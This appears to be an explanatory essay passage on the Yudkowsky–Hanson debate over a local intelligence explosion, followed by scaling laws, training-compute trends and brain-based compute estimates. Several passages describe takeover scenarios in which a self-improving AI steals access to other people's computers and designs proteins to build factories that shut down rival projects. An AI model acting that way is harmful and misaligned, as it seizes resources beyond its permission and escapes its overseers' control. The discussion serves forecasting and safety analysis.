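Even if only ten insights are missing, they may be very hard to find. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, was optimistic about engineers because natural selection, which did find a design for intelligence, is such a poor designer. A mutation that improves an animal's fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that comes to

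2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations,

and the mutation has only about a 6% chance (2*s*) of spreading at all. Evolution cannot plan ahead or imagine a finished design either. It made up for this with brute force, and Yudkowsky cites an estimate that it tried 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it arrived at humans. He acknowledged that the real difficulty could be much greater, because nobody is around to notice the planets where evolution failed.

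This is a reason to think people can eventually design an intelligent machine. It is much weaker evidence that a dozen people can, since engineers as a whole might succeed at something that would take any one group of them centuries.

Hanson answered with the example of a real team that had tried something similar. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer, proposed that his group should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and keep going. He was right about a lot, and in 1968 the group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the group radically more productive, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful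 tools also depend on thousands of small insights from the people who build and use them.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out how quickly and directly a project can use its own output. Engelbart's colleagues had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI could change the system that does its thinking.

Others made similar arguments in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a 2010 forum thread about the Singularity Institute. One commenter suggested that AI researchers expected something like the Manhattan Project, with resources to match the difficulties they saw every day. The commenter contrasted this with an "AI-Kitty Hawk", named after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, in which a few people in a basement get lucky and find the last missing insight. Someone objected that first prototypes usually achieve little, even for machine tools and computers, which are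 used to make more of their kind. Another commenter replied that Kitty Hawk would have gone differently if aeroplanes had been as good at designing aeroplanes as at flying.

The Institute reasoned that if a team in a basement could build a self-improving AI, a careful team could too, and that the careful team had to do it first. In 2006 its website asked for money to build one, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate posted some 15 years after it began. The Institute wanted to make what it called "Friendly AI", with benevolent goals that stay the same as it rewrites itself. In 2011 Yudkowsky joked that a better name for the Institute would have been the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

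By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the Institute as too small to do all the necessary research and wanted it to get other people started through conferences, visiting fellowships and papers. But in his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky still thought it might be feasible to give one "nice" project enough of a lead to win. He added in a footnote that such a project should have the smartest researchers if progress depends most on better algorithms, and the most computing power if it depends most on hardware.

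### Improvements that feed on each other

Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to explain the third step. In a lump of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons that may split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows until something stops it if *k* is above 1.

For an AI, *k* is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, the first unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. For any *k* below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 1.1, each round is 10% bigger than the last, and after 50 rounds the AI is gaining about 117 times as much per round as it did at the start.

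The time each round takes also matters. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, and without that delay the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, a round is slow if it has to wait for somebody to build a chip factory, and fast if it can rewrite its code or rent or steal access to more computers. Yudkowsky's explosive scenario needs a *k* well above 1 in the fast rounds.

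He set out three possibilities:

| Return on improvement | What happens | Main reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | The AI improves a little and stops | In many computing problems, each further gain takes exponentially more work |
| *k* slightly above 1 | The whole economy speeds up over years | Growth has been roughly exponential for decades, and no single project contributes much of it |
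| *k* well above 1, with short rounds | One AI races ahead | Human brains evolved without needing exponentially more selection, and people could never upgrade their own brains |

Yudkowsky roughly attributed the middle row to Hanson, who had not confirmed that this was fair. Hanson did think that the relevant loop involved the whole world. He pointed out that people had used computers for decades without much effect on the economy's growth rate, because innovation depends more on having good ideas and trying them in the right places. Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets, which cannot do the work of a brain.

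Good's original argument for an intelligence explosion assumed a machine better than any human at everything, but Yudkowsky thought that was far more than necessary. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human beings through a vast number of trials. Human engineers are far more intelligent but make far fewer attempts. An AI somewhere in between might succeed in improving itself by trying more designs than engineers could and choosing them more sensibly than evolution did. Each improvement would also immediately help it design the next, whereas the brains of *Homo erectus* played no part in designing the species that followed.

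He was much less sure of this than of the general idea. AI researchers kept building programs with new combinations of intelligence and computing power, and none had taken off, so he put the chance that the next one would take off well below 50%. He also thought that a program as intelligent as a mouse might be no good at improving programs like itself, and that people would have to do the work until the AI could do real computer science. As an upper limit on the ability needed, he suggested a fast AI with the abilities of John von Neumann, working on many problems in parallel. He reasoned that if such an AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either.

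None of this gives a value for *k*. Fermi could calculate when his reactor would start because he understood uranium, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood intelligence nearly as well. Economists have since tried to answer the same question numerically, using models of AI-run research.

### Plentiful hardware

In the 2008 posts quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, and that a superintelligence could design such a mind that needed even less computing power. He rejected Moravec and Kurzweil's argument that AI had to wait for computers as powerful as the brain. Hall put a good personal computer in 2007 at 10¹¹ operations a second, which would make Yudkowsky's guess at least a thousand times lower than Moravec's estimate for the brain.

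He also expected machines to think much faster than people. His laptop ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron runs at about 200. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. But comparing cycles ignores the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, which all work at once. If a mind takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run at human speed, it takes 10²⁰ FLOP/s to run a million times faster, the equivalent of a billion laptops like Hall's.

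If advanced AI needs little hardware, the result is a hardware overhang, a stock of existing computers much larger than a newly found AI program needs. Chips from previous decades would already be in offices and data centres, and the program could spread to them immediately. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected an AI to use this extra hardware both to run many copies of itself and to run them faster, which would amplify any improvement in the software. Carl Shulman, one of the co-authors, developed the idea with Anders Sandberg in another 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. They observed that if software is holding AI back, the longer the software takes to develop, the more hardware will be available and the more abrupt the change could be.

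Suppose a mind needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as Moravec thought, and a data centre has 200,000 chips that each run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Together the chips run at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so a team that had been testing one AI would suddenly have enough computing power to run two million at human speed.

The arithmetic leaves out memory. If each chip has 100 GB, the data centre has 20 million GB in all, and the number of copies depends heavily on how much each mind has to store:

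| What one mind needs | Copies the data centre can run |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 10 GB (Byrnes's first guess for an adult brain) | 2 million |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 100 GB (his later guess) | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 100,000 GB (Moravec's figure) | 200 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (simulated firing neurons), ignoring memory | 200 |
| 10²² FLOP/s (simulated electrical activity), ignoring memory | None at full speed |

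Copies that know the same things could share most of their memory, as a chatbot's users share one set of parameters, so the figures in the second and third rows may be too low. But a mind that needs 100,000 GB would have to be spread over a thousand chips, which would spend much of their time passing data to each other. In the last row, the whole data centre could run a single mind at a fiftieth of human speed, so there is no overhang.

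The overhang argument therefore allows the winning project to grow. A few people with a few computers might find the program, but the AI would become dangerous by taking over a great deal of other people's hardware. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the AI buys or steals access to far more computing power than it started with. The Institute's case did not depend on hardware continuing to improve. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) explicitly declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that progress in hardware determines progress in software.

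Hanson took the overhang more seriously than the other steps, but for a different technology. He thought the most likely route to machine intelligence was to scan a human brain and run the result on a computer. An emulation is useless if it is only almost right, but as soon as it works it is as capable as a person. If computers were already cheap when a group got the first emulation to work, that group could make a great many copies very quickly. He told the audience in 2011 that this concrete scenario fitted many of Yudkowsky's concerns. He still considered it fairly unlikely because he expected computing power to be the last requirement to become cheap enough. The first emulation would then be expensive, and others would have time to catch up.

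### Keeping a lead

A takeoff can be local only if the leading project improves faster than its ideas spread. Yudkowsky illustrated this by comparing economies with species. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, largely because China could easily import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors this way because genes do not pass between the two species.

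He thought AI projects in 2008 were more like species. They wrote most of their own code, and their designs differed so much that one program could hardly use what another had learned. He argued that even two copies of the same program would form their own concepts from experience and store their thoughts in effectively different languages. If so, an AI that improved itself would keep most of the benefit.

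Hanson expected the variety of AI designs to disappear, because new technologies often start with many designs before nearly everyone settles on whichever works best. Once AIs had similar designs, they could trade parts and improvements, and a project that kept to itself would miss out on everyone else's work. Even if it knew thirty things that its rivals did not, they would know thirty others. He also thought firms were bad at keeping secrets. Yudkowsky answered that organisations willing to do what secrecy required could keep secrets, and gave America's National Security Agency as an example.

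The two men also drew different lessons from history. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. But according to Hanson, farming spread about half through farmers moving into new territory and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Hanson concluded that the first to get a new technology had tended to gain less from it as information became easier to copy.

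Sufficiently fast improvement would override all this. If a project were seven days ahead when its AI began to improve very quickly, that lead could be enough to develop technology for shutting down its competitors. Yudkowsky suggested that it might work out how to design proteins, order them from a laboratory that delivers in 72 hours, and use them to build microscopic factories. Hanson agreed that faster improvement makes a local takeoff more likely if everything else stays the same. But he did not expect everything else to stay the same, and if the rest of the economy were doubling every month, a year would be a long time for a project to work alone.

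By 2013, Yudkowsky was a little less sure that there would be a single winner. He had come to think a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", partly because of Hanson's argument about standard designs and partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster as a result of their programmers sharing ideas. He still leaned strongly towards a single winner, mainly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement.

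### After the debate

The 2011 debate took place at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The audience voted before and after it on whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would dominate a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people agreed with Yudkowsky that they would, and 40 sided with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so Hanson won, though both sides lost votes. The moderator called the poll highly unscientific, and Hanson thought it proved little because contrarians usually win such debates. The vote also did not cover how many people or computers the winner of an intelligence explosion would have.

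In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom left open how large a project would be needed. He thought that copying a human brain would probably take a large project, because it needs a lot of equipment and many kinds of expertise. He thought AI could come from anything between a big research programme and a single person. The field as a whole might do decades of work, and a few people might then supply the last idea and put everything together. He considered this more likely if earlier research was public and if the first self-improving program was simple. He expected a larger project to win if the program had many parts that needed careful tuning, or if people had to load it with knowledge by hand. His answer therefore depends on whether AI mainly needs a few insights or a lot of content, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about.

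Hanson read the book and was not persuaded. In a 2014 post, "I Still Don't Get Foom" (quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he accepted that machines would probably become better than people at nearly every mental task. He still found it hard to believe that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go from weak to dominant in a few weeks.

The reviewer in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later went through some 700 pages of the debate and looked for predictions that events had since tested:

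| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, in the reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
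| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall. AI researchers had mostly settled on one kind of program, the neural network, and largely on one design for it. People routinely adapt a network trained for one job to another, and can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging their parameters. The reviewer also pointed out that the compute used for AI training runs had doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, which would have greatly surprised anyone who shared Yudkowsky's views in 2008.

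Hanson was right that capable AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but people on the project he admired were trying to type it in. Modern systems get it from text during training, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that reads the Internet, though this took far more computing power than he had expected. He had written that he could not rule out a large agency developing AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, but he didn't give that possibility much weight.

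These predictions were also side issues. Neither man claimed that a basement project would succeed by any particular date, and some people, including Byrnes, still think a new method could make AI possible on very little hardware. But the record is evidence against two of the reasons for expecting such a project to succeed, the claims that compute would hardly matter and that projects could not use each other's work.

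In a written discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had suggested when arguing with Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than he had predicted. He still thought that an AI at about von Neumann's level, with access to its own code, could very likely turn itself into a superintelligence. But he now allowed that the AI's abilities might increase a great deal before then just because people ran it on more hardware and trained it for longer.

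## Why did expectations shift towards very large training runs?

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train a program that beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs. People who expected small teams to make the big discoveries could cite this result as evidence. Eight years later OpenAI used about 670,000 times as much computation to train GPT-3, and much of the debate had shifted to how far AI could get through scale alone.

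### Two gaming cards

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the neural network now called AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, each program could make five guesses at what a picture showed. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

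Some of the improvement came from new ideas. A simpler formula for the artificial neurons made one test network learn six times as fast, and randomly switching off half the neurons in two of the layers helped stop the network from just memorising its examples. But this type of network already existed, and using it on large numbers of detailed pictures had taken too much computation until graphics chips became fast enough. This fits Hanson's view that most successes in AI come from cheaper hardware.

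Hardware also limited the result. Each of the two cards had only 3 GB of memory, so the team split the network between them. Training took five or six days. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to do better simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger image datasets. Their success therefore supported the small-team view at the time but also suggested that this view might not hold for long.

### A 300,000-fold increase

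OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 blog post usually known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known results that had used a lot of computation for their time. For AlexNet, OpenAI multiplied the operations needed for one picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through them, and got about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. As a check, it multiplied the speed of the two graphics cards by the training time and an assumed 33% utilisation, which gave nearly the same answer.

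AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, took about 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2018, training compute for the largest results had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Faster chips explained part of the increase, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips. Even so, OpenAI thought the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost less than $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could still have bought.

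Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that growth at that rate could not last long because the experiments would soon become unaffordable. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post about the same trend, describes the researcher Ben Garfinkel as pessimistic for a similar reason. They were right that the rate would not last. GPT-3 appeared about 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied it by about 550. Training compute kept growing over the longer run, though more slowly than OpenAI had measured.

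### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that throughout the history of AI, general methods that can use more computation have always worked best in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers, he wrote, plan their projects as if the amount of computation they have will stay the same, so they build in what they know about the problem, which helps at first but later holds the program back.

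He gave four examples. In chess, researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won through massive search. In Go, programs succeeded about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

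Sutton takes nearly the opposite view to McCarthy, who saw heavy computation as a sign that a program's designers had not understood the task. On the questions Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, Sutton agrees with Hanson that the contents of a mind are endlessly complex, but he is closer to Yudkowsky in concluding that programmers should leave those contents out and build only a general method for learning them.

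Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" makes a stronger case for choosing scalable methods than for spending heavily on computation. He favors relying on computation because it gets cheaper by itself, so a small team with a scalable method could just wait. He also chose his examples after the results were known, and human insight still played a part in them. He acknowledges that modern vision programs have a few built-in assumptions, such as that an object looks much the same wherever it is in the picture.

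### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Kaplan and colleagues expressed the argument for scale mathematically in January 2020. They trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted the next token in text it had not seen. Their measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct token a probability of *e*⁻², or about 14%.

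The loss fell along smooth curves called power laws. Doubling the number of parameters reduced it by about 5% if the model had enough text to learn from. When the researchers divided the compute budget in the best way, the loss was proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is the training compute, so ten times more compute reduced it by about 11%. The details of the design mattered surprisingly little. The ratio of a network's width to its depth could change 40-fold with only a slight effect if the total number of parameters stayed the same.

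OpenAI then tested the prediction on a much bigger model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of GPT-3, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss followed the earlier curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with little or no deviation.

The larger versions were also more useful. Earlier language models usually needed thousands of extra training examples for each new task, whereas GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input. It answered 71.2% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA, slightly more than a system that had been trained for the test and could look up documents. It did much worse than specialised systems on some other tests. For example, it answered 29.9% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with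 44.5% for a specialised system.

OpenAI had followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. With ten times more compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded from over 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the model and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Training adjusts a model's parameters by smaller and smaller amounts as a run goes on, and part of the difference arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for these reductions in every run. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a timetable of their own.

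Hoffmann's team at DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory, tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but learned from more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also took about a quarter as much arithmetic to run.

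### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- ***L*** is the loss.
- ***N*** is the number of parameters and ***D*** is the number of training tokens.
- ***E*** is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next.
- ***A*/*N*^α** is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
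- ***B*/*D*^β** is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
- ***A*, *B*, α and β** are numbers fitted to the experiments.

The published values of these numbers were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph and found the original formula did not fit them well. The DeepMind team had rounded the numbers too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The refitted values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

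The example model from earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, has that ratio. The table compares it with a model trained with ten times as much compute, and with the best model that a single RTX 4090 could train in a year at full speed.

| | One card for a year | Example model | Ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
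| Parameters | 4.7 billion | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Training tokens | 93 billion | 2 trillion | 6.3 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Total loss | 2.23 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Typical probability of the right token | 10.8% | 14.2% | 14.8% |

Ten times more compute cuts the total loss by only 2.4%, but removes a third of the part that training can affect. Halving that part takes roughly 50 times more compute. The formula gives a smaller gain than Kaplan and colleagues' 11% because their curve lets the loss fall towards zero, although they recognised that the improvement would eventually level off.

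Predictions for very large models are less certain than the formula suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as the predicted model gets further from the models used to fit it. The last column of the table assumes about 20 times more compute than Chinchilla used. The rule that models and training text should grow together has held up better. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from another of DeepMind's graphs and again found that the two should grow about equally, though with far more uncertainty than DeepMind had reported.

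### From error on text to abilities

The scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, but not what the model will be able to do. The refitted formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference is little more than 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the exam questions. A small improvement in loss can therefore come with a much larger improvement on some tasks, but the formula does not predict which ones.

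One of GPT-3's tests shows how uneven the effects can be. The model had to supply the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues presented the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several worked examples, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20% and the largest model's rose by 10%. The loss had not indicated that the same format would help one model and hurt another.

Long tasks are harder still to predict. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out that a model that is right 95% of the time can easily go wrong in a 20-step conversation. If errors are independent, it gets through all 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a model with 99% accuracy per step. Barak expected the last few percentage points of accuracy to need disproportionately more compute.

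He also estimated the cost of scaling models up to useful human-level work. He assumed that a system able to replace workers in many office jobs might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. Because bigger models also need more text, the training cost grows with the square of the model's size. At 2022 prices, he estimated that training would cost $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. He believed that generally useful AI was probably achievable but would take more than scale.

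### Training compute since AlexNet

Estimates of training compute now span a factor of about a billion. The first two figures in the table come from OpenAI's post, the next two come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and the last two are Epoch AI's estimates. PaLM was a Google language model, and Grok 4 is from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 at full speed |
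|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 53 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 120 years |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 950 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,600 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 years |

The last column, which uses the card's 32-bit speed, shows how far the largest runs moved out of a small project's reach. Training compute doubled about every six months from GPT-3 to Grok 4. A small group could buy faster chips over the same period, but nothing close to a thousand times faster.

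The later figures are rougher. OpenAI counted AlexNet's operations from a published design, but companies have kept most details of GPT-4 and Grok 4 secret, so outsiders have to infer the compute from what the companies disclose. There may be no public estimates for the closed models of 2026. The series also includes only the biggest runs of their time, so it doesn't show how much compute most AI research used.

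### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

From 2024 the leading companies also began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting the finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a language model that has already learned from text attempts many problems, usually in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model to combine the two methods.

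Longer reasoning shifts some of the compute from training a model to running it. The example model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so a 100-token answer takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much. Producing 600 million such answers uses as much compute as the model's whole training run.

Barak had expected something like this in 2022. Speaking at a normal rate takes about 10,000 tokens an hour, but a system that does a person's job also has to think, and may have to generate many answers and choose the best. He estimated this would take between 100,000 and a million tokens an hour, at a cost of $10 to $100 for each trillion parameters in the model. The compute needed to run a human-level system could then determine whether it was worth using, even after someone had paid to train it.

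Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with the original training. Suppose the example model makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 6.4 × 10¹⁰ tokens. Writing them takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and learning from them takes another 6, which adds up to 5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 4% of the compute for the original training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would take about 40% of the original training compute, and a hundred times as much would take about four times the original.

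GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's explanation is roughly that OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 mainly by training a very large model on text, but for GPT-5 it could get more improvement for its money by doing a lot of reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Doing the same on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

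### Whether large runs are necessary

This evidence may show only where companies spent their money. They had a method that improved predictably, so they could estimate the result of the biggest run before paying for it. Nobody could offer investors a similar forecast for an untested idea. The record of training compute might look the same even if there were a much cheaper way to reach human-level AI.

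OpenAI's own post provides some of the best evidence for this objection. It lists important results that needed very little compute, including the Transformer, the network design that GPT-3 and nearly all later language models use. Training the largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 16 times as much as AlexNet and would take one RTX 4090 about 26 hours at full speed. The researchers' experiments would have taken more compute. Several other standard methods needed less than AlexNet. Compute requirements also fall as methods improve. According to OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, the Transformer beat an earlier translation system with 61 times less training compute.

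The case for scale rests on research results as well as on what companies chose to buy. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of nearly the same design on the same amount of text, and the larger ones did better on most tasks. Because this is close to a controlled experiment, it is good evidence that more compute caused the improvement. The small discoveries on OpenAI's list also led to far more capable systems when others scaled them up. The Transformer's inventors had used it to build a translation program. GPT-3, a Transformer trained with about 40,000 times more compute, could translate, answer trivia questions and write news articles.

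These experiments compare large and small versions of the same method. They show that a small project using today's methods will probably fall well behind a large one, but they can't rule out a different method that needs much less computing power. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that design details hardly matter is limited in the same way, because they mostly varied the proportions of a Transformer.

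### Who changed their minds

In 2016, many AI scientists still expected software to be the main bottleneck. Luke Muehlhauser, who had co-written the Singularity Institute's *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy that year and found that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to held this view. He illustrated it with the honeybee: computers had probably matched its brain's computing power for some time, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could look after itself in the wild. He put very little weight on forecasts from hardware trends, partly because estimates of the brain's computing power differed so widely. But he also noted that the distinction between hardware and software progress was blurring, since people credited the recent success of neural networks to the combination of algorithms and graphics chips.

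A few years later, Open Philanthropy took hardware more seriously, and by 2020 it was publishing long studies of how much computation human-level AI might need, beginning with Carlsmith's report on the brain. Estimates of training compute became a standard part of AI forecasting, which they had not been when Moravec and Kurzweil were writing.

By 2021, Yudkowsky gave hardware and longer training a bigger role than he had in his debate with Hanson, but he still expected the rest of the progress to come from self-improvement.

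Byrnes still thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough for a program that works like the brain. Nobody has found a way to write such a program yet, and scaling laws for Transformers are only weak evidence about how much compute it would need.

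## Can comparisons with the brain tell us how much computation training needs?

Scaling laws don't establish how much compute would produce human-level AI. In 2020, researchers at Open Philanthropy returned to the human brain for an estimate, since it is the only thing that everyone agrees has human-level intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places their work in a line of forecasts that began with Moravec and Kurzweil. Unlike the earlier forecasts, it asked how much computation was needed to train a human-level system as well as to run one.

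### A new estimate of the brain's speed

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do anything the brain can do. He relied most on counting the signals that pass between neurons, as Bostrom had done in 1998:

1. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
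3. In the simplest models, it takes about 1 FLOP to work out what one signal does to the neuron that receives it. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated.
4. Multiplying the number of signals by the FLOP for each one gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. That takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the model is. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Bostrom's count was at the top of this range largely because he assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second.

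Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within the same range, though he was less sure of this. He expected the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, to add little. Neuroscientists cannot yet check much of this, because they have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal behaves normally.

Carlsmith's second method was to scale up from one part of the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can also anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would scale up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treated this as only weak evidence that his own range was too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the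 task requires.

He also looked at the visual cortex, which processes what the retina sends. A network that roughly matches human accuracy at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. The visual cortex has roughly 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count alone would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is probably much too low, because the visual cortex does much more than recognize objects.

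The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP's worth of work in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith only briefly discussed a fourth method, based on how much information the brain's parts can send each other.

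He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. Twelve RTX 4090 gaming cards reach 10¹⁵. He was estimating how much computation would be enough, not the minimum, and compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

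### One childhood of computation

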